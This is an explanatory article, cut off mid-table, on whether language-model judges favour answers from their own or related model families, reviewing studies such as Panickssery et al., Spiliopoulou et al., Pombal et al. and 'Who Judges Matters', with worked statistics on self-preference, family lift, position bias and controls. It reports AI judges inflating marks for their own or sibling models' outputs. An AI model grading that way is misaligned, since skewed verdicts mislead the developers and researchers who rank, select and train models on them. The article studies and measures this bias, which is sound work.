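# Whether AI judges favour the outputs of related models

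## What does it mean for a judge to favour a related model?

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. Developers and researchers increasingly use large language models (LLMs) to grade text as well as write it, which is called "LLM-as-a-judge". They do this because most questions people ask chatbots have no answer key, and human graders are slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared the judgments of OpenAI's GPT-4 with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students, on 80 two-part questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human graders in 85% of cases, while the human graders agreed with one another in 81%. Developers and researchers now use model judgments to help rank models, select training data and guide development.

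The usefulness of those verdicts depends on the judge being impartial, but some judges show self-preference, meaning they rate their own answers higher than the quality warrants. A further question is whether judges also overrate answers from related models: those from the same developer, those that descend from the judge or share an ancestor with it, and those trained on the same data or feedback.

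### How a language model judges

A judge is a language model instructed to evaluate outputs, and a candidate is a model whose output it evaluates. The same model can be both judge and candidate, under different instructions. Judging has three common formats.

In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then names the better one or declares a tie. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a user asked what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, and then how this affects daily life. GPT-4 chose an answer that explained the effects on interest rates, inflation and employment over one that repeated phrases about the money supply. The order of the answers can affect the result, so researchers often ask twice with the positions swapped and count a win only when both verdicts agree.

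In direct scoring, the judge sees a single answer and gives it a number. A travel blog post about Hawaii, for example, might receive 8 out of 10. What an 8 means depends on the judge, so these scores are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge changes.

In rubric-based evaluation, the judge marks each criterion in a list as met or unmet. HealthBench, OpenAI's test for medical chatbots, uses criteria written by physicians, each worth between −10 and 10 points (*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, 2026). Suppose a user reports chest pain, and the rubric assigns 7 points for advice to call an ambulance, 3 for asking when the pain began, and −5 for recommending a drug without asking about other medicines. If the judge marks only the first and last criteria as met, the answer earns 2 points. Other rubrics include criteria that a program can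 check, such as whether the answer follows an instruction to use no commas.

### How researchers found self-preference

Zheng and colleagues also produced some of the first figures on the problem by comparing how often each model won under different AI judges with how often it won under human graders. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than the humans did, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favoured some other models. Because the data were limited and the differences small, Zheng and colleagues did not conclude that self-preference existed.

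A second line of evidence came from a different kind of automatic grader. Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, studied evaluators that give no verdict in words. Their score for a summary is the probability that the underlying model assigns to it, added up over its tokens (the word fragments that models process):

score(h) = Σₜ wₜ log p(hₜ | h₁, …, hₜ₋₁, S)

Here h is the summary, hₜ is its token at position t, wₜ is a weight (usually the same for every token), and S is the source article or a human-written reference summary. Liu and colleagues ran 20 such evaluators on summaries of 500 news articles from each of two collections. The evaluators tended to give the highest scores to summaries from their own underlying model, most clearly when the score did not use a human summary. This is perhaps to be expected, since a model tends to write what it finds probable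 and the score measures that probability. The available human ratings covered too few summaries to show how much of the advantage was undeserved.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked three instruction-following models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, to compare summaries of news articles without naming the writers. They averaged each judge's confidence over both orders of presentation. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with a confidence of 0.7. If GPT-3.5 agreed about their quality, it would prefer its own with a confidence of 0.3, and the two figures would add up to 1. The sum was greater than 1 for every pair of judges, so at least one judge in each pair favoured its own summaries, although the sum doesn't show which.

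Panickssery and colleagues then tested whether the judges could tell which summaries were their own. GPT-4 did so with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing better or worse, self-preference rose and fell roughly linearly with recognition. The researchers took this as evidence that judges prefer their own text because they recognise it, but acknowledged that the correlation does not prove this.

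Some of the early evidence has since weakened. A judge may choose badly on a question it cannot answer itself, whichever model wrote the answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by comparing how a judge votes on its own answers with how it votes on another model's. Only 51% of the examples in previous findings remained statistically significant, though these accounted for almost 90% of the measured self-preference.

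### Why leaving the judge out seemed enough

If a judge favours text because it recognises the text as its own, the obvious remedy is to have another model do the grading. Liu and colleagues recommended this, as did Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Justice or Prejudice?*, compared the average mark that each of six judges gave its own answers with the average mark that other models gave the same answers. Alibaba's Qwen2 gave its own answers 7.64, while other models gave them 6.58. For three judges, the two marks were within about a tenth of a point, and ChatGPT gave its own answers a lower mark than other models did. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) repeated the advice to use a separate judge, calling it an effective way to reduce the bias.

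The remedy assumes that a judge favours only its own outputs, but Liu and colleagues' results already gave some reason to doubt this. T5 evaluators of various sizes and training gave higher scores to summaries from models based on Google's T5 than evaluators based on other models did. A shared training dataset also seemed to matter, even between T5 and BART, a separate model from Facebook. T5 evaluators with extra training on XSUM, a collection of one-sentence news summaries, preferred the output of BART models trained on XSUM to that of T5 models without such training. This preference could instead reflect length, because evaluators trained on XSUM also favour short summaries.

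*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) presents Arena-Hard, a test whose default judge is OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. On average, that judge ranked GPT models slightly higher than human voters did, and Claude models lower. This is only a hint that judges favour related models, because the GPT average may include the judge's own answers, so ordinary self-preference could explain the whole gap. The medical study *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) has the same problem. Its judges ranked answers from their own family more favourably than outside judges did, but the calculation includes each judge's own answer, so it cannot show whether sibling models benefit apart from any self-preference.

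A clean test has to exclude the judge's own answers and measure the preference that remains. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) holds the candidate fixed, varies the judges, and asks whether the candidate gets more support from the judge of its own family than from judges of other families. This literature calls the extra support family preference, family bias or family-conditioned preference. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a guide to testing LLM applications, tells developers to always use a judge from a different family than the system under test.

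### What two models can share

Two models with different brand names can still be related, because they can come to share something at several stages of their development.

A model's architecture is the arrangement of layers and connections through which it processes text. Models in the same family usually share an architecture but differ in size. In pretraining, a model learns to predict an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Rival developers' models may share no weights but still be trained on many of the same pages. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) raises this point against reserving one family of models only for judging, since the judge may still favour models trained on overlapping text.

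A developer can build a new model by continuing to train the finished weights of an existing one, so the new model starts with everything the old one learned. This further training, called fine-tuning, uses a smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour. Two otherwise separate models can learn from the same set, as BART and T5 did with XSUM.

The examples may also come from another model. In distillation a teacher model writes answers and a student learns to imitate them. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained students from two other developers, Mistral and Alibaba, on the answers. Those students share no starting weights with their teachers, yet they may take over a good deal of the teachers' style and format. (Li and colleagues' term "preference leakage" refers to the inflated marks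 such a student may get from a judge related to its teacher.)

Training on feedback usually comes last. People or another model compare pairs of answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. A model trained on AI feedback can pick up another model's preferences without copying its sentences. Two models can also pick up the same human preferences if their developers use the same published ratings.

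These routes may affect a judge differently. Shared pretraining text seems most likely to give two models the same knowledge and the same gaps, while a common teacher would pass on habits of phrasing and layout. An experiment that compares model families by name measures all these effects together.

### Kinds of relatedness

Li and colleagues distinguish three ways a judge can be related to the model that wrote a student's training data: the two can be the same model, one can inherit from the other, or both can belong to the same family. Their experiments also divide families into series, which correspond roughly to generations. The same distinctions work equally well for a judge and a candidate.

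| Relation | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Judge and candidate are one model | GPT-4 grading answers by GPT-4 |
| Inheritance by weights | One model starts from the other's weights | Vicuna-13B, built on Meta's LLaMA-13B |
| Inheritance by outputs | One model learns from text the other wrote | Vicuna and Alpaca, students of GPT models |
| Same family, same series | Versions from one generation of a developer's line | GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo; Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
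| Same family, different series | Versions from different generations | GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo; Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.0 Pro |

Vicuna appears twice, and it shows how quickly the labels become confusing. The researchers who built it took the weights of Meta's LLaMA and trained them on conversations that users had held with ChatGPT, so it is related to both Meta's and OpenAI's models, though its name indicates neither. These relationships get more complicated with each generation. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of judges that handle images as well as text, includes a model called LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B, which inherits much of its training procedure from an earlier LLaVA model and also has ties to Meta and OpenAI through Vicuna.

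A brand name can also suggest a closer tie than exists. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o both carry the GPT label, but Li and colleagues suggest that such generations differ in architecture and training data. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) places GPT-5 in one family with gpt-oss-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has released publicly, but OpenAI has not disclosed enough about GPT-5's training for outsiders to say how much the two have in common. Google's Gemma 3 models are a more straightforward family because they differ mainly in size.

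Researchers use family names to decide which models are related, largely because the names are public and most training data is not. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that most models are probably related to some degree, through distillation or similar training data, and that how best to define and measure relatedness "remains an open question". If the supposedly unrelated models in a comparison are distantly related to the judge, it may favour them somewhat too, which would make the measured family preference too small. One alternative is to ignore names and measure how similar two models' answers are.

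### Three readings of a high mark

A judge may give a related model a higher mark than an unrelated one because the related model wrote the better answer. Strong developers tend to produce several strong models, so when a judge comes from a leading family, related models will often deserve to rank near the top.

The judge and the related model may instead share an idea of what a good answer looks like. Both may have learned to value headings, caution or a full explanation where another reader would prefer two blunt sentences. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* described a version of this for multiple-choice questions. The judge in effect answers the question itself and checks whether the two answers match. Similar models give similar answers, so they tend to mark each other correct, and the commenter added that the same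 would happen with two humans. On matters of taste, such a judge favours a style, and it would reward an unrelated model that wrote in that style just as much.

The remaining possibility is unwarranted favour, where the judge gives a related model's answer a higher mark than it deserves and is less generous to unrelated models whose answers are no worse. The comparison with unrelated models is essential because, as Pombal and colleagues point out, a judge may overrate every model. "Favour" here describes a pattern in the marks and does not imply a motive. Similarly, Panickssery and colleagues use "self" without claiming that a model has any notion of itself.

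The second and third readings overlap when the shared idea is wrong. If two sibling models have learned the same false date from their training text, one will mark the other's mistake as correct without recognising anything about its author. The mark is still unwarranted, and it counts as family preference by the definition used here, even though the judge would have given the same mark to an unrelated model that made the same mistake.

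Vicuna's scores from GPT-4 show how hard the three can be to separate. In Zheng and colleagues' test, LLaMA-7B scored 2.74 out of 10, and a Vicuna model made by fine-tuning it on about 3,000 selected conversations scored 5.95. The fine-tuning raised its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, only from 35.2 to 37.3. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a small set of conversations can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers. Human graders ranked the models in that study much as GPT-4 did, so much of the gain was probably real for users too. But Vicuna learned its style from a model related to GPT-4, and we can't tell from the score alone how many of the extra points came from that.

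## How can favouritism be told apart from better answers?

We can't tell from a judge's verdicts alone whether it favours related models or those models write better answers. Researchers therefore compare its verdicts with those of judges from other model families, human graders, or a program that checks the answers. Each comparison rules out some explanations other than favouritism, but not all.

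### Comparing judges instead of candidates

In this example, three model families, A, B and C, each supply one model as a judge and a different one as a candidate, so no judge grades its own answers. Every judge compares the candidates two at a time on the same questions. The invented figures below show each candidate's win share, which is the fraction of its comparisons that it wins, counting a tie as half a win.

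| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C | Own family minus average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.38 | +0.21 |
| Judge B | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.38 | +0.06 |
| Judge C | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.44 | −0.09 |
| Own judge minus average of the others | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.06 | |

The obvious test is to compare, along each judge's row, the figure for its own family with the average for the other two. Judge A gives its own family 0.64 and the other two an average of 0.43, a gap of 0.21. Judge C gives its own family 0.09 less than the average of the others. By this test, judge A is heavily biased towards its own family, judge B slightly, and judge C is biased against its own.

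But judges B and C also put candidate A first, with 0.58 each, so most of judge A's gap reflects a preference that all three judges share. Reading down a column removes that shared preference, because it compares different judges' scores for the same candidate. The same-family lift is the difference between the score from the candidate's own family's judge and the score from the other judges. Candidate C gets 0.44 from its own family's judge and 0.38 from each of the others, a lift of 0.06, and candidates A and B get the same lift from their own judges. Judge C therefore favours its family as much as judge A does, even though candidate C is so weak that it still loses most of its comparisons.

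*Who Judges Matters* shows algebraically why the two readings disagree. It splits the share that judge j gives candidate c into four parts:

P(j, c) = μ + a(j) + b(c) + g(j, c)

The overall average, μ, is 0.5, because each comparison divides one win between two candidates. The judge's generosity, a(j), is zero in this design, since a judge that gives one candidate more must give another less. The candidate's general strength, b(c), is how far its average share across all judges lies above or below 0.5. The interaction, g(j, c), is the remainder, the extra support that this judge gives this candidate. To make the split unique, the researchers require the b terms to sum to zero across candidates and the g terms to sum to zero for each judge and for each candidate.

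In the example, the candidates' average shares are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, so their strengths are +0.10, 0 and −0.10. Every judge has an interaction of +0.04 with its own family and −0.02 with each of the others. With three families, the row comparison works out as 1.5 × (b + g). That gives 1.5 × 0.14 = 0.21 for A and 1.5 × (−0.06) = −0.09 for C. The column comparison is 1.5 × g, which is 0.06 for every family, because the candidate's strength cancels out. (With four families the multiplier is 4/3.)

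The mistake made a large difference in real data. The researchers had judges from four families with public weights (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare every pair of candidates on 194 prompts, in both orders, for 9,312 verdicts. The row figures made Qwen look strongly biased (+0.160) and Yi not at all (−0.004), but Qwen was also the strongest candidate and Yi the weakest. Across the four families, the row figures correlated at 0.95 with the candidates' Bradley–Terry ability, a strength rating calculated from wins and losses. The column figures were all positive and correlated at −0.24 with ability. Four families are very few for a correlation, but the algebra predicts the same pattern.

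Comparing different judges on the same answers also works when they rank several answers at once. In the medical study *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, judges ranked answers from their own model family, including their own, 1.27 positions higher than judges from outside the family did.

The column comparison measures a judge against other judges that may be favouring their own families. In the example, the panel gives candidate A an average of 0.60, so the lift of 0.06 is the gap between one judge that is 0.04 above that average and two that are 0.02 below it. The method also needs at least three families. With only two, any rise in one candidate's score lowers the other's by the same amount, so the two lifts are always equal and we can't tell from them which judge is responsible.

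Differences in how sharply judges separate good answers from bad ones can also look like favouritism. Suppose no judge favours its own family, but the family that writes the best answers also supplies the most discerning judge. Judge A gives the three candidates 0.65, 0.50 and 0.35, judge B gives 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, and judge C, the least discerning, gives 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45. Candidates A and C then both have a lift of 0.075, A because its judge scores good answers higher than the other judges do, and C because its judge scores bad answers higher than the others do.

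Difficulty telling answers apart can't explain every result in *Who Judges Matters*. The other judges gave Gemma an average share of 0.459. If a Gemma judge merely had this difficulty, the share would have moved towards 0.5, but it rose past that to 0.543. Yi's share rose from 0.421 to 0.497, which the same difficulty could in principle explain.

### Comparing a judge with human graders

With a measure of quality from outside the panel, we can ask how a judge treats two answers that are equally good. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answer 596 prompts and then judge one another's answers as well as their own. Three trained people also scored each answer on qualities such as completeness, conciseness and helpfulness, and the average of their scores served as the reference score. The researchers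 then fitted this regression:

judge's score = α + δⱼ + βⱼS + γⱼ·own + λ_F·relative + η_d + ε

The terms are as follows:

- α is a constant, the same for every judge.
- δⱼ is the general leniency or harshness of judge j.
- S is the human score, and βⱼ is how strongly judge j's marks rise and fall with it.
- "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γⱼ is the judge's self-preference.
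- "Relative" is 1 if another model in the judge's family wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so λ_F is the family preference. All judges in family F share one value.
- η_d allows for the quality being scored, because AI judges might, say, be more generous than people about conciseness.
- ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

The "own" and "relative" terms are never both 1, so a judge's fondness for its own answers does not count as family preference.

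A judge's average scores can hide or exaggerate favouritism if human scores are not taken into account. Suppose a judge gives each answer 0.8 times its human score, plus 0.10 if a related model wrote it. If human scores average 0.50 for related models' answers and 0.60 for the rest, the judge's averages are 0.50 and 0.48, because the bonus makes up for the worse answers. If the human average for related models is instead 0.70, the judge's averages are 0.66 and 0.48, and the gap of 0.18 is nearly twice the bonus. The regression would recover the 0.10 bonus in both cases. It also gives each judge its own β, so it can allow for some judges being more discerning than others.

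When applied to the real scores, the method found a positive family preference in the GPT and Claude judges but not in the Llama or Mistral judges. The reliability of this result depends largely on two assumptions about the human scores.

The regression assumes that, apart from favouritism, judges and people have the same preferences. Suppose a judge likes long answers more than people do. If related models write long answers, the judge will give them higher marks than the human scores predict, and the regression will count the difference as favouritism. If they write short answers, the judge's preference for length could hide real favouritism. Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested for this by adding a separate length term for each judge, based on how an answer's length compared with the other answers to the same prompt. Their estimates barely changed, but they acknowledge that style and other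 differences could still affect the results.

The regression also needs human scores that track quality closely. If those scores are noisy, it underestimates how strongly the judge responds to quality. When the relatives really do write better answers, some of the credit they deserve then ends up in the family term. In a simple version of the model, the error is

error in λ = β × (1 − r) × quality gap

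where r is the share of the variation in human scores that reflects real quality, and the gap is how much better the relatives' answers are than everyone else's. With β at 0.8, r at 0.5 and a gap of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate is 0.02 too high. If the relatives' answers are worse by the same amount, it is 0.02 too low. An error of that size would matter, since Spiliopoulou and colleagues describe 0.02 as comparable to the self-preference they measured.

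The human scores were probably quite noisy. All three raters agreed 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, averaged only 0.28. It reached 0.47 for helpfulness and completeness. Alpha tends to be low when nearly every answer gets a high mark, as happened here, because raters would often agree by chance. Even so, if the answers hardly differ in quality, small rating errors can be large compared with the real differences.

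As a check, the researchers replaced the human scores with scores from AI judges. They removed one family's answers and judgments from the data, used that family's average marks for the remaining answers as the reference, and repeated this for each family. For example, Claude judges' marks could serve as the reference for testing GPT judges. The GPT and Claude family preferences remained substantial. This makes it less likely that noise in the human scores produced the whole result, but the new reference includes any tastes that AI judges share.

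### Counting the failures a judge lets through

Some tasks need no human graders, because a program can check the answers. Pombal and colleagues take only the criteria that a candidate failed and calculate how often the judge wrongly marks them as passed:

O(judge, candidate) = failed criteria the judge passes ÷ all criteria the candidate failed

To measure family preference, they average this rate over the judge's relatives, leaving out the judge itself, and divide by the average for unrelated models:

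family overestimation ratio = average O for relatives ÷ average O for unrelated models

Dividing one pass rate by the other corrects for general leniency. A judge that passes 60% of failures from related and unrelated models alike is a poor judge, but its ratio is 1. If it passes 75% of related models' failures and 60% of other models' failures, the ratio is 1.25. Related models don't automatically raise the ratio by performing better, because the calculation excludes their correct answers.

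The ratio can become very large when the judge rarely makes mistakes about unrelated models. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, GPT-5 passed only 1.88% of unrelated models' failed tests, and its family ratio was 11.91. It therefore passed about 22% (1.88% × 11.91) of the failures of gpt-oss-120B, its only relative in the study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed more of its own relative's failures, about 27%, but its ratio was only 1.62 because it also passed 16.6% of unrelated models' failures. GPT-5's gap in percentage points is about twice as large as Claude's, while its ratio is more than seven times as large.

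A small denominator also makes the ratio sensitive to slight changes. If each judge had passed one percentage point more of the unrelated failures, GPT-5's ratio would have dropped from 11.9 to about 7.8, but Claude's only from 1.62 to about 1.53.

For very lenient judges, by contrast, the ratio can make favouritism look negligible. On IFEval, a test of whether models follow checkable instructions, Gemma 3 4B passed 95.8% of unrelated models' failed answers. If it had passed all of its relatives' failed answers, its ratio would still have been only 1.04. Its actual family ratio of 1.03 looks small but is close to that maximum. A ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the two percentages used to calculate it.

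Some failures are also harder to spot than others. A strong model may write code that breaks only on one unusual input, while a weak model's code may be wrong from the first line. Any judge will miss more of the subtle failures, and models related to a strong judge tend to be strong too, so a judge that passes more of their faulty code may not be favouring them. Pombal and colleagues found evidence that strong models' failures are harder to spot when they measured how accurately their 12 judges, taken together, assessed each piece of code. About 68% of gpt-oss-120B's failed tests came from code that the judges assessed with less than 70% accuracy, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B.

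They therefore repeated some comparisons with answers of similar difficulty, or only on tests that both models had failed. Compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 was 6.2 times as likely to pass its own failed tests, and still 5.5 times as likely when both models had failed the same test. These checks concern a judge's own answers. GPT-5's family ratio would need the same checks to show how much of it comes from gpt-oss-120B making subtler mistakes.

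### When the order of the answers decides

If a judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, a bias toward the first answer won't be mistaken for favouritism toward related models, but the judge may still be unreliable.

In *Who Judges Matters*, the judges changed their verdict in 55.4% of pairs when the answers swapped places. We might put this down to random indecision, but random indecision alone can't reverse more than half of all pairs. Suppose a judge has a preferred answer and picks it with probability p each time, whatever the order. A reversal happens when it picks the preferred answer on one reading and the other answer on the other reading. Since either can come first, the probability is

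p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

The chance that the two readings disagree is highest when p is 0.5, meaning the judge picks at random, and even then it is only 0.5. If p varies from question to question, the average still can't exceed 0.5. This assumes that the readings are independent and that the order has no effect on p, so a disagreement rate clearly above 50% means that at least one of those assumptions is false.

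A judge that follows only position picks whichever answer comes first with some probability q. When the answers are swapped, it reverses its verdict if it picks the same position both times. The probability of that is q² + (1 − q)², which is never below 0.5. The Gemma judge reversed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs, which fits a judge that picks the first answer about 88% of the time. Yi's rate was 53.4%, only slightly above the minimum. Llama's 47.3% and Qwen's 42.1% are below it, but a mild order effect could also produce such rates.

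If a judge changes its choice when the two answers swap order, counting the pair as a tie keeps position alone from favouring either answer, but it also discards any real preference in that pair. Suppose a judge changes its choice in 79% of pairs and chooses its own family in 70% of the rest, where an impartial judge would choose it in half. The family's overall share is then 0.79 × 0.5 + 0.21 × 0.7, or about 0.54, so a preference of 20 percentage points shrinks to about four. Roytburg and colleagues instead average the probabilities that the judge gives each answer in the two orders, which can preserve a preference too weak to overcome the effect of position.

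*Who Judges Matters* reports that the average lift rose from 0.067 to 0.211 when only pairs where the judge gave the same verdict twice were counted. It doesn't treat the larger number as the true lift, because the selection depends on the verdicts themselves. The selection also changes the mix of judges, since Qwen supplies many more consistent pairs than Gemma does.

### When the judge can't answer the question itself

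A judge that guesses on questions it can't answer will choose its own wrong answer about half the time. Counting each of those choices as self-preference will make a judge with no such preference often appear to favour itself.

Roytburg and colleagues control for this by changing the author and keeping the question. They take a question on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference model's answer and record the probability that the judge chooses its own. They then replace the judge's answer with one from another model that was also worse than the reference answer, and ask again. If s(x, y) is the probability that the judge prefers answer x to answer y, its excess preference for itself is

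excess = s(judge's answer, reference answer) − s(other model's answer, reference answer)

averaged over all such questions. If several other models also gave a worse answer, the researchers average over them.

On the MMLU knowledge test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5%, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, so it was probably just uncertain. Llama 3.3 70B seemed to favour itself, giving its own wrong answers an average of 65.4%, which was 23.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

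Across reproductions of four earlier studies, with 16 models and nine datasets, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and the researchers conclude that only 10.4% exceeds the control. The paper's abstract instead applies the 89.6% to the results that stayed statistically significant, which would mean nearly the opposite, but the detailed results fit the researchers' conclusion.

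Results varied widely around the average. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended instructions, Qwen2.5 32B kept more than half of its measured self-preference, which fell from 22.3% to 11.9%. On news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 ended up below zero, meaning they were less likely to choose their own poor summaries than other models' poor summaries. Some reduction was almost inevitable, because the original measure counted every vote for the judge's own worse answer, including votes that came from guessing or from mistakes unrelated to favouritism.

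The same control could work for model families, because it doesn't require the judge to have written the answer. We would replace the judge's own answer with one from a related model that was worse than the reference answer, and compare it with an equally poor answer from an unrelated model. The reference answer would have to come from a model unrelated to either.

The difficult part is choosing an unrelated model's answer for comparison, because related models may make the same mistakes. Suppose the judge and its relative both answer B to a question, an unrelated model answers C, and the correct answer is D. The judge may prefer the relative's answer simply because it matches its own. Comparing the relative's answer with any wrong answer from an unrelated model would count this as family preference. Comparing it only with answers from unrelated models that also chose B would remove this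 effect and show whether the judge also prefers the relative's reasoning or style. Roytburg and colleagues tried this kind of restriction for self-preference, using only models that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and got broadly similar results with more statistical error.

Their main analysis offers only indirect evidence about families. It includes the judge's relatives among the other models, so if judges favour relatives too, the control is too generous and the analysis understates self-preference. When the researchers repeated the analysis without relatives, the results differed only marginally. Relatives may therefore have received little extra favour in these data, but this isn't a direct test, because the main analysis averaged relatives together with unrelated models.

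We also can't use the 89.6% to cut the family preferences reported in other studies by nine-tenths. Pombal and colleagues already compare a relative's failures with unrelated models' failures, so a judge that guesses equally often about both gets a ratio of 1. In the column comparison, every judge assesses the same answers. Neither method counts every wrong vote as favouritism, though uncertainty can still distort the first if some mistakes are subtler than others, and the second if some judges are less discerning.

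### What judges can't reveal about one another

Comparing judges, even perfectly, cannot reveal a preference that they all share. Suppose all three judges in the table give more credit for headings and bullet points than readers do, and family A uses the most of them. Candidate A's share might then rise by 0.05 with every judge, to 0.69, 0.63 and 0.63, but its lift would still be 0.06. The extra 0.05 would be counted in b, the candidate's general strength, so it couldn't be distinguished from better answers.

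Judges from different families share some errors. Pombal and colleagues examined criteria that every candidate had failed, so the right verdict was always "not met". Judges from five families agreed more than chance would predict, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench. Since the right verdict never varied, the judges must have tended to wrongly mark the same failures as "met".

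Comparing judges' scores doesn't show which judge is right. If judge A gives a related model 0.64 and the others give it 0.58, judge A may be scoring too high. But the others may be scoring too low, or judge A may be the only one able to follow a correct but unusual argument. A majority vote doesn't settle the matter, and it can hide favouritism if the judge under test has a vote. On HealthBench, where no program can check the answers, Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges as their reference score. Against that reference, gpt-oss-120B had a self-preference ratio of 1.00, meaning no self-preference, but the ratio rose to 1.26 when they removed its own family's vote.

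Only evidence from outside the panel can resolve this, and for open-ended answers that mostly means human judgements. For *Who Judges Matters*, two researchers in language processing labelled 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. Adjusting for their verdicts barely changed the estimated family preference. But the two agreed on only 266 of the 400 pairs, and the paper acknowledges that smaller differences in quality could have gone unmeasured.

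## Do judges score related models higher on open-ended answers?

Most judges tested on open-ended answers favour related models. The preference is usually small, and some judges show none or favour unrelated models. The two most detailed tests used different formats. Spiliopoulou and colleagues asked judges to score one answer at a time and found a preference in two of four families. In *Who Judges Matters*, judges chose between two answers, and all four families showed a preference. Llama is the only family in both tests, and its results seem to conflict.

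### Scoring one answer at a time

In November 2024, Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected one answer to each prompt from each of nine models, 5,364 answers in total. The prompts were 396 questions and instructions, many from chatbot users, and 200 news articles to summarise. The models were Claude v2, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and 70B (8 and 70 billion weights), Mistral 7B and Mistral Large. The judges and the human raters used the same guide to score each answer for completeness, conciseness, helpfulness, factual correctness, sound reasoning and faithfulness to the source.

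Only the GPT and Claude judges showed a family preference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, gave generous scores to both older Claude models. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet had almost no self-preference, so a judge can apparently favour related models without favouring itself.

The researchers chart their estimates of family preference but don't give the values. If family preference were as large as the self-preference they found, about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, a judge using a five-point scale would score a related model one point too high on about one answer in twelve. That could still change a ranking, because most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0.

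Each family estimate comes from very few models. The GPT estimate depends on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o judging each other, the Llama and Mistral estimates also come from one pair each, and the Claude estimate comes from three models. The published confidence intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because the calculation treats all scores as independent even though a judge that scores an answer highly on one of the six qualities will tend to score it highly on others.

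The GPT result held up on a second dataset, HELM Instruct, which has crowdworker ratings and answers from older models. GPT-4 again showed a family preference, though its only relative there was GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other judge, Claude v1.3, had no relatives in the data. In the main data, the GPT and Claude preferences remained when the researchers removed answers by the two weakest models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and when they allowed for a curved relationship between human and AI scores.

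The noisy human ratings remain the weakest part of the study. To check them, a more experienced team rated 210 of the answers. On average, 91% of the original ratings fell between that team's lowest and highest scores, but the correlation between the two teams' ratings was only 0.33. Since nearly every answer scored well, raters could score within the right range without distinguishing a good answer from a slightly better one. The regression has no separate term for each candidate's general strength, so it relies on these ratings, or on the AI scores that replaced them in one check, to remove real differences in quality.

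Judges may also like certain styles, such as structured formatting, more than people do. Spiliopoulou and colleagues allowed for length but not for formatting. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) analysed about 10,000 pairs of answers that both people and GPT-4-Turbo had compared. They measured how closely each set of choices followed a trait, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for perfect agreement. For structured formatting, GPT-4-Turbo's choices scored 0.29 and those of the human groups scored 0.22 to 0.26. If GPT models use more formatting than others, a difference like this could account for part of the GPT family preference.

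### Choosing between two answers

The main judges in *Who Judges Matters* were the larger models of their families, with 27 to 72 billion weights. The researchers also tried Falcon 40B but excluded it under rules they had set in advance, because it declared a tie in 88.5% of its verdicts. The prompts came from three public collections of questions and instructions.

The table gives the share of comparisons that each candidate won, first with the judge from its own family and then with the other three judges. The last column comes from a second run with smaller judges. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

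| Candidate's family | Share from own family's judge | Average share from other judges | Same-family lift | Lift in second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 (0.056 to 0.111) | 0.115 (0.066 to 0.166) |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 (0.050 to 0.103) | 0.083 (0.042 to 0.122) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 (0.050 to 0.102) | 0.037 (−0.001 to 0.076) |
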